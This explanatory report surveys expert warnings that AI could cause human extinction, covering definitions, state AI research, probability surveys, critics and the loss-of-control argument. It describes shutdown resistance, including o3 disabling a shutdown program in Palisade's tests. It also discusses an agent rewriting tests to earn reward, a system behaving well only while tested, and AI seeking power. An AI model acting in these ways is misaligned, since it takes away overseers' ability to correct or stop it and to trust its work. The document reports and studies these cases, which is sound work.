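# Expert warnings of human extinction from AI, and what they mean for AI research by states

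## What do "extinction risk" and "state AI research" mean?

Hundreds of artificial intelligence (AI) scientists and the heads of several companies that build AI have warned that the technology could wipe out humanity. Many of them signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that placed the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments make the laws and sign the treaties that could restrain AI, but they also fund AI research, buy its products and do some of the research themselves. People in this debate use words such as "extinction" and "superintelligence" in more than one sense, so two speakers can seem to agree or disagree while talking about different things.

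### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that every human dies because of AI. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban on superintelligence, says the experts mean "extinction" literally, as the death of everyone on Earth. The 2023 statement doesn't define the word, so this is ControlAI's interpretation, but it matches the ordinary meaning.

Philosophers have found even this idea hard to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) finds two faults with defining the worst case as the extinction of the human species. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe has to be dying out too early. And the species itself may not be what matters. If our descendants evolved into something else, or if machines that think and feel replaced us, an impartial observer might see no great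 loss. She therefore proposes the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Under this definition, it would not be a catastrophe if conscious machines killed every human and then flourished, yet people who warn of extinction from AI want to prevent that outcome. What they mean by extinction is closer to the death of every human.

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or an event that some people survive but that permanently removes humanity's power over its own future. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which grouped the annihilation of intelligent life that began on Earth with outcomes that "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. In Greaves's examples of the survivable kind, a nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a remnant living at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever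 rising again, or a dictatorship might use new technology to control the whole world permanently. Greaves also points out that someone living just after such a takeover could not know for certain that it would last. Extinction is a definite event, but any estimate of existential catastrophe therefore includes a guess about the far future.

A global catastrophe can be far less severe than extinction. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), a collection of essays on dangers ranging from nuclear war to general artificial intelligence, sets the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review. The Second World War killed more than 50 million people, several times that threshold, but came nowhere near causing extinction, and within a few decades the world's population was far larger than before. Bostrom had already classed a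 world war fought with conventional weapons as "endurable", by which he meant only that humanity could recover from it.

These terms overlap in practice. Congress wrote the narrow meaning into American law in 2022, and the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines "existential risk" as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". An American official and an Oxford philosopher can thus use the same phrase for different sets of events. Probabilities can be ambiguous in the same way. ControlAI's page about extinction quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on the odds that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could mean that everyone dies or that most people survive.

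### What companies build, and what could go wrong with it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. Developers then feed the model an enormous quantity of text, and the model repeatedly guesses the next word, or piece of a word, which is hidden from it. After each guess, a program measures how far off it was and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved it. After trillions of such steps, the model can continue almost any text sensibly, which requires it to have learned a great deal about grammar, facts and reasoning.

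A second stage of training makes this predictor useful. People or other AI models rate its answers, and training strengthens whatever earned high ratings. Developers also give it problems with checkable answers, such as in mathematics or programming, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Engineers measure the calculation used in training, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as an addition or a multiplication. The largest training runs use more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and require buildings full of specialised chips. The finished model is a file that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run.

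An AI agent is a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. Software around the model gives it a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs. The model picks a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is done or someone stops it. An agent can therefore act on a bad decision itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has to be followed by a person.

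Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It can arise because developers do not write an agent's aims into it directly. They choose the examples and the scoring, and training finds weights that score well. For example, developers who want working programs might reward an agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, but an agent that learns to rewrite the tests gets the same reward. Misalignment differs from misuse, in which the system does what a malicious person asked, and from loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system. A misaligned system that people can switch off is a nuisance or a local danger, and much of the argument about extinction concerns whether people could always switch such a system off.

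That worry grows as AI becomes more capable. AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. ControlAI defines it more strictly, as a system that can outperform any human, company or nation at any task, and concludes that humans would most likely lose any contest with one. That conclusion mostly follows from the definition. It is harder to say whether anyone can build such a system, and how soon.

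One proposed way there is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI more capable, and the next AI does the same, better or faster. The cycle might not speed up, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last, or the work could be held up by a shortage of chips or by experiments that take months however intelligent the experimenter is. But if it did speed up, people might not be able to check the work fast enough. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in late 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

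This idea predates the AI industry. In a 1965 essay, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, argued that a machine better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He added that this machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided it was docile enough to stay under control. For decades that condition got little attention outside science fiction. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and doubted that people could confine it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded an institute in 2000 to speed up the creation of such a machine, then changed his mind and spent his career on how to make one safe. Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 volume covered general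 AI alongside nuclear war. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* reached a wide readership with the fullest argument yet that an extremely capable machine could still have aims incompatible with human survival. These arguments were all theoretical, since no system at the time came close to the abilities in question.

### Four forms of state AI research

State AI research is AI research that a national government, such as the US or Chinese government, runs, pays for, directs or conceals. A programme run by a US state such as California would not count.

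In a government laboratory, public employees or the staff of a publicly owned site do the work on the government's machines. The Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched in November 2025, resembles this model. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025) describes it as an effort, on the scale of the Manhattan Project, to speed up scientific discovery through federal AI infrastructure. The Manhattan Project was the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb.

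Under a contract, a government pays a company or university to do research. The contractor hires the people and usually keeps much of the know-how. In the 2000s, for example, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid SRI International to develop a software assistant for military staff. SRI spun off a company from the project, and the result was Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones.

In a closer partnership, the state decides which system the company builds, to what specification, and who may know about it. In the Manhattan Project, the chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran the reactors that made plutonium at Hanford, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, while the US Army set the task and imposed secrecy. In an AI partnership of this kind, the company would supply the engineers and chips, and officials would decide what to train.

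In a covert programme, the government hides the research or its purpose. Britain kept the existence of Colossus, its electronic codebreaking computers of the Second World War, from the public until the 1970s. Any of the other arrangements can also be covert, since a secret programme still needs a laboratory or a contractor.

This scheme is hard to apply to frontier models, because companies build the strongest ones and governments are among their customers. A ministry is doing AI research if it pays a company to train a special version of a chatbot on classified documents, but not if it only subscribes to the chatbot. Adapting models, testing them and advising on them fall between these cases and could be classified either way. Because a model is a file, a bank and an air force can also use the same weights. Research that a company did for commercial reasons can then become a military capability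 when the model is sold, without any official having directed the research.

An American arrangement of June 2026 shows how hard it is to separate state research from private research. The order behind it was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the order puts the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying service, into a working group with the civilian cybersecurity agency and the Treasury. The group is to develop a secret benchmark that the NSA will use to decide which new models count as "frontier". Companies take part voluntarily, at least formally, and may ask about unfinished models. The research that produced the model remains private, but the work on the benchmark is state research whose contents are secret,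 and it may well influence what the company does next.

So an agreement that bound only government laboratories would leave out most of the world's strongest AI, and one that covered every supplier would regulate much of ordinary commerce. Negotiators would have to agree on red lines, which are uses or behaviours of AI that the agreement would forbid outright, and on verification, which is how the parties check that the others are complying. Both have to work under the pressure of an AI race, meaning competition in which each side gives up caution to avoid being overtaken. Politicians use "race" more loosely. The order that launched the Genesis Mission, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance", and a country could in principle compete hard in that sense without neglecting safety.

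### "Super Intelligence" as an official American word

Readers of American government documents written since September 2026 may also be confused by the term "super intelligence", which replaced "artificial intelligence". Trump announced the change at the United Nations on 22 September. "It sounds much better", he explained, as The New Indian Express reported in *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). A week later he signed the order that put the change into effect, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

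The word he chose already had a meaning, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the move as rebranding AI with an existing term of art. The order uses the word in a different sense from Good and Bostrom. Giella quotes its definition, which is borrowed from the definition of artificial intelligence already in American law: a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Spam filters and software that recommends films both meet that definition.

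The legal effect is small. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), agencies must use the new name in any new letters, websites, reports and policy papers, but existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old one. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition of the new term, Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). On 6 December, Giella still gave the borrowed definition.

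Readers who know only the older sense of "superintelligence", a machine cleverer than all of humanity, may misread government announcements that use the term. In October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice-president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its remit is AI in general, and one of its early products was guidance for companies on complying with the law, but such readers might think it was set up to build or contain such a machine. The Department of Energy also announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". In the older sense, this would mean the government is building what the experts warn about. Giella found that half of the dozen projects listed from the department's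 science office still had "AI" in their names; one of them is a tool for reasoning about what lies underground.

Spelling helps a little in telling the two meanings apart. Technology companies usually write "superintelligence" as one word, while the order uses two capitalized words. But journalists do not keep to this distinction, and Giella's headline uses the single word for the government's term. Other American officials have refused the change. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to continue writing "artificial intelligence", and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models that meet or nearly meet the older, higher standard.

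The confusion over terms could do the most harm when someone proposes a rule. In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, by which he meant a kind of system that does not yet exist. Under the executive branch's new terminology, the same ban would cover even spam filters.

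## Which experts say AI could cause extinction, and how likely do they think it is?

The best-known expert warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, engineers and executives signed it, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

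The signatories near the top of the statement included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran the three companies with the strongest models, also signed. Professors from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed too. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio and was leading AI research at Meta, had not signed on the day of release, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) said that none of Meta's leaders had signed.

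The sentence contains no probability, date, remedy or account of how AI would kill anyone. The organisers kept it short because they thought experts found the worst risks hard to talk about, and they wanted to show how many shared the worry. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sign. The list of signatories is good evidence that many experts take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

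The statement was also easier to sign than a demand. Two months earlier, more than a thousand people, including Elon Musk, had called for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. Hinton refused to join them, saying that people in China would carry on even if Americans stopped (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*). By October 2025, he and Bengio had gone further and signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe (The Decoder, *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*).

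### The warnings of September 2026

AI company employees issued new warnings in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quote two Anthropic colleagues who supported him the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (how to prevent misalignment), put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Hubinger's warning was about future systems, and he considers the risk from current ones low, according to Maxwell (2026), in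 *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

Paul Christiano supported the warning the next day, and Chivers (2026) featured him most prominently in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Christiano once ran alignment research at OpenAI and later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 9 September he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained why and estimated a 4% risk over the next year, and 15% over three years, that a rapid acceleration in AI would lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". If that happened, he wrote, most people could die. His probability that everyone dies this way must therefore be lower than these figures. He also wrote that the numbers express his subjective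 beliefs and that he has no model that could produce precise ones.

By mid-November he had raised his estimates, telling a podcast that an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he had been struck by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He was speaking for himself, not the board. Going from 4% to roughly 10% in ten weeks may be a sensible response to the news, but it also shows how little constrains such estimates.

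Other well-known estimates are hard to compare because people have given odds on different events. One figure in the table below comes directly from *The Problem*, a paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded in 2000. Ryan Greenblatt's comes from a summary of an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026). The rest are second-hand, from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

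| Who | Event | Period or condition reported | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | "doom", undefined | none | under 0.01% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Geoffrey Hinton | human extinction | none | 10–20% | Axios |
| Yoshua Bengio, in 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | none | 20% | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
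| Dario Amodei, in 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none | 25% | Axios |
| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | some form of AI takeover | by 2040 | 35–40% | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | human extinction | none | about 50% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | human extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
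| MIRI's research leadership | human extinction | without an aggressive policy response soon | over 90% | MIRI |

People in the field call any of these numbers a "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, and lists of them can mislead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Christiano's as 46%, which is the probability he gave in a 2023 blog post that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post he put 22% on an AI takeover and 20% on most humans dying, and a journalist could have quoted any of the three as his p(doom). The figures from Williams and MIRI are also conditional. They apply if governments do little, and would be lower if governments acted.

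Some of the gravest warnings come without a numerical estimate. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks it "could be more likely than not" that humanity loses all power and goes extinct. Soares (2026) writes in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth dies.

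### What AI researchers say when someone surveys them

Famous estimates are a poor guide to what the field thinks, because reporters quote people with striking opinions. A survey at least puts the same question to a defined group. The largest survey of AI researchers on extinction so far is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. They wrote to more than 20,000 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues, and offered to pay them for answering. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers responded, a response rate of 15%. The results are now three years old, which is a long time in AI.

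Grace and colleagues gave different wordings of the extinction question to random groups of respondents. They asked one group of 1,321 how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording covers other existential catastrophes as well as extinction. The median answer was 5%. The mean, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites for comparison, was 16.2%.

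Another 661 people estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting specifically from human inability to control advanced AI. That can't be more likely than the outcome resulting from AI advances of any kind, yet the median estimate was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to picture, and psychologists have seen people make the same mistake with other risks. All respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more.

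The mean answer, 16.2%, is far above the median, 5%, because a minority of very worried respondents pulls it up. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Suppose eleven people say 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 44 and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is just over 16%. If the people who said 44% and 80% had said 10% instead, the mean would be below 7% and the median would still be 5%. Probabilities can't be negative, so answers near zero can't go much lower to balance the very high ones. Campaigners tend to quote the mean, while their opponents tend to quote the median. The median describes a typical researcher. The mean is the better choice for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, because it gives weight to the possibility that the worried minority is correct.

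It is harder to tell how reliable either number is. Few respondents were specialists in the question, and only about 10% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. Those who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities, perhaps because thinking about the risks makes people worry, or because worried people think about them more. The answers about timing were also inconsistent. As a group, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every job only by 2116. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems, but by the autumn of 2026 it was producing hundreds of theorems.

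Estimates depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. At a public event at Harvard, an audience that had chosen to come and hear about AI risk gave a mean of about 50% to a question adapted from the 2023 survey. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an overall estimate of 10% from 241 models by 33 developers, which were asked the same question. The models learned from human writing about AI, including these surveys, so their estimate is more a reflection of human views than an independent opinion.

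### Specialists against forecasters

Knowing how AI works and being good at predicting the future are different skills. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to compare them in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the two groups that took part. One group was specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general, and the other was "superforecasters", people who had proved unusually accurate on questions about the near future. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

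The 88 superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, according to Grace and colleagues. The median was 3% among AI specialists and 4.75% among the 15 specialists in existential risk. Because there were so few AI specialists, the true median for such people could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 10%. The superforecasters gave a median chance of about 2% that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the specialists gave 12%.

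Discussion did little to narrow the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to work out why. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, after hearing each other's arguments, the worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the 0.12% given by the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters.

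The superforecasters earned their strong record by predicting events a few months or years away, and they have underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. When the institute scored all the short-term questions that had come due, the two groups had done about equally well, so the scores are no reason to prefer either group's view of extinction.

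The tournament's organisers also found that a question's format can greatly change the answers of people without training. When they asked college graduates about existential risk from AI, the answers were nearly a million times lower if the question included the odds of some rare events as examples. Specialists are probably less affected by format, but they are not immune. The tournament's background reading listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, and four of them were exactly 5%.

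The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's newest results on catastrophe, from May and June 2026. The panel forecast the chance of an AI-caused disaster that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years (over 800 million deaths), rather than the chance of extinction. The forecasts depended heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance of such a disaster at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work, the figures rise to 5% and 10%. The higher figures look more relevant, because systems that produce hundreds of new mathematical results are already more than assistants. Almost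 any path to extinction would involve a disaster of this size, so a forecaster's figure for extinction should be no higher than their figure for such a disaster, and is probably much lower.

Superforecasters do take the dangers of AI seriously. Their median estimate was a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. They disagree with the experts about whether such harm would grow to threaten humanity as a whole. Some panellists, for example, expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a large one could happen.

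Even a careful panel can produce misleading numbers. For one question in its first report, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict what other panellists would say, then presented the results as probabilities of the event. After readers noticed the error, the institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

### Those who think the danger is remote or imaginary

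LeCun's disagreement is mainly technical. He has argued for years that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, because predicting text doesn't teach a system how the physical world works or how to plan in it. In 2024 he wrote that researchers should have at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat before they worry about controlling superintelligence, and told *The Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI as a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds a different kind of AI. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against the view that language models cannot reason or plan. They have less bearing on his other argument, that engineers will make advanced AI safe as they did jet engines, by improving the design step by step. That worked for jet engines because people survived the early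 failures and learned from them. He and Hinton disagree about whether the same would be true of superintelligence.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a July 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from orbits and the laws of physics, but extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and nobody can test how good that judgement is for an event that happens once or never. Their longer 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, also argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did, so societies will have time to adapt.

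The surveys mostly support the view that these estimates are unreliable. One estimate doubled when the question became narrower, and Christiano does not claim that his own is a measurement. But governments still have to decide how much to do, and one that does nothing because the estimates are poor is in effect treating the risk as zero, which most forecasters are unwilling to do. Even the superforecasters' 0.38%, multiplied by eight billion people, comes to about 30 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor would rightly object that this multiplies an unreliable number by a large one. They prefer policies that make sense whatever the probability is, such as strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Those who fear extinction answer that such measures would do little against a superintelligence. The estimates are too unreliable to establish whether the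 risk is 1% or 20%, so a policy that makes sense only at 20% needs some other justification. But most people who have given an estimate, including many sceptics, think the risk is more than negligible.

### Do the companies gain from the alarm?

The warnings of September 2026 came weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Axios noted that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or "fear marketing". Critics say that talk of extinction makes the product sound powerful and invites regulation that only the largest firms could afford to follow. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The news site Zeteo published Soares's essay and asked the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx to write the opposing one. On his podcast,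 *Tech Won't Save Us*, Marx has long argued that the industry's grand claims about AI, including the frightening ones, help it win investment and political favour.

The charge fits some of the people involved better than others. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and said he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's value. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, so he had no model to sell then. Meta, which had as much to gain from hype as its rivals, did not sign the 2023 statement. A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, but it is a reason to look for people without that motive, and the 2023 survey reached thousands of researchers who had not volunteered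 a public warning.

People who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely to take a job building it, so agreement inside the companies is weaker evidence than it looks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of what company leaders were saying about imminent superintelligence. But company staff see models months before anyone else does, and the panel has moved toward their view. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

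### Does it draw attention from present harms?

Timnit Gebru, who led research on AI ethics at Google until the company forced her out in 2020, argues that warnings about a future machine let people and companies escape blame for the harm they do now. In March 2023 she and three co-authors replied to the call for a pause by listing harms that AI companies were already causing, such as exploiting low-paid workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands. In a 2024 paper, she and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of human-level AI to a family of ideologies with roots in eugenics, and argued that nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is meant to do everything. They recommend building tools with a defined purpose, which engineers know how to test. A ban on superintelligence would have some of the same effect, so she disagrees with people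 like Soares more about who is to blame than about what to stop building.

Most experts who worry about extinction also worry about AI's present harms. The press release for the 2023 statement called for action on harms that people already feel. In the survey of the same year, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same about rulers using AI to control their populations. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether one worry drives out the other in three experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which still concerned them more.

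Those experiments measured the opinions of ordinary readers. They did not test Gebru's objection where it is strongest, which is with legislators and research funders. Both have limited time and money, and a committee that spends its session on superintelligence may not get to software that screens job applicants.

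## How could AI kill everyone?

Most people who warn of extinction describe the same chain of events. Someone builds a superintelligence, in the older sense of the word. It pursues aims that nobody intended, people fail to stop it, and everyone dies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give the fullest recent version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The most developed case against this scenario is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published a few months earlier. Other researchers describe a slower process, in which people lose power to AI without any system attacking them.

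### The loss-of-control argument

Writers word the argument differently, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Companies or governments will build AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, including the kinds that bring power, such as science, hacking, strategy and persuasion.
2. This AI will have aims that its developers did not intend.
3. Power helps with almost any aim, so the AI will try to gain power and to prevent people from switching it off.
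4. People will fail to correct or stop it in time.
5. Once the AI is in control, everyone will die.

The conclusion requires all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power). Someone who gives each premise 50% should give the conclusion about 3%. Moderate disagreement about the premises therefore leads to a tenfold disagreement about extinction, which helps explain why experts' estimates differ so much. This arithmetic can also mislead, because few people will call any single premise certain, so dividing an argument into more premises tends to lower the estimate even if the danger is the same.

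On the first premise, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human intelligence is nowhere near a physical limit. A brain has to fit inside a skull, its cells signal far more slowly than transistors do, and nobody can copy it. AI companies are openly trying to build something more intelligent, and their models already do part of the research. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, examined the risks of this automation at Anthropic, with access to much unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. But the reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

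Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence and power are different things, though they don't deny that AI will improve. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but can do far more because of their tools and institutions, and AI will be among those tools. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the world's unpredictability to limit even the cleverest forecaster or strategist. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle whether they are right, because a computer can find and check a proof without contact with the outside world, while seizing power requires facts that are slow to collect and the cooperation of other people.

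The second premise rests on how developers make these systems. Training rewards behaviour without examining the aims behind it, so Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers grow an AI more than they design it. Their favourite comparison is with evolution, which "trained" humans only to pass on their genes. Humans developed a taste for sweetness, which once led them to ripe fruit, but they later invented contraceptives and calorie-free sweeteners. An AI that behaved well in training might likewise pursue strange aims once it had new options.

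Unlike evolution, however, developers can choose the examples, look inside the model, and start again if they dislike the result. Narayanan and Kapoor add that businesses try out new systems on unimportant jobs first, so one that badly misread its instructions would fail long before anyone trusted it with important ones. This is a good argument about systems that misunderstand their instructions, but a weaker one about a system that understands what its developers want and has other aims, since it could behave well for as long as people were testing it.

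Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set out the third premise in 2008, and Bostrom developed it. An AI with almost any aim will do better if it has more money, more compute and more freedom to act, and it will achieve nothing if someone switches it off. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for a class of simplified decision problems. For most goals an agent could have in these problems, the best strategy keeps its options open, which includes staying switched on. But the theorem covers only perfect strategies, which trained models do not follow, and it gives all possible goals equal weight, although training does not produce goals at random. Turner has since warned against applying it to real systems. The premise also applies less to an AI with short-term aims. An agent whose only aim is to finish this afternoon's task has little use for control of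 a country, but companies are training agents to work on longer and longer jobs.

Scientists on a United Nations panel found in July 2026 that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reported. In the best-known case, from 2025, the research group Palisade told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down while it was working through a set of problems. In a few runs, the model disabled the shutdown program. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions stated plainly that shutting down took priority over the problems. Palisade later reported that some models resisted even with such instructions. These results are only weak evidence that AI systems seek power, because a confused model can behave the same way in such a test as a power-seeking one.

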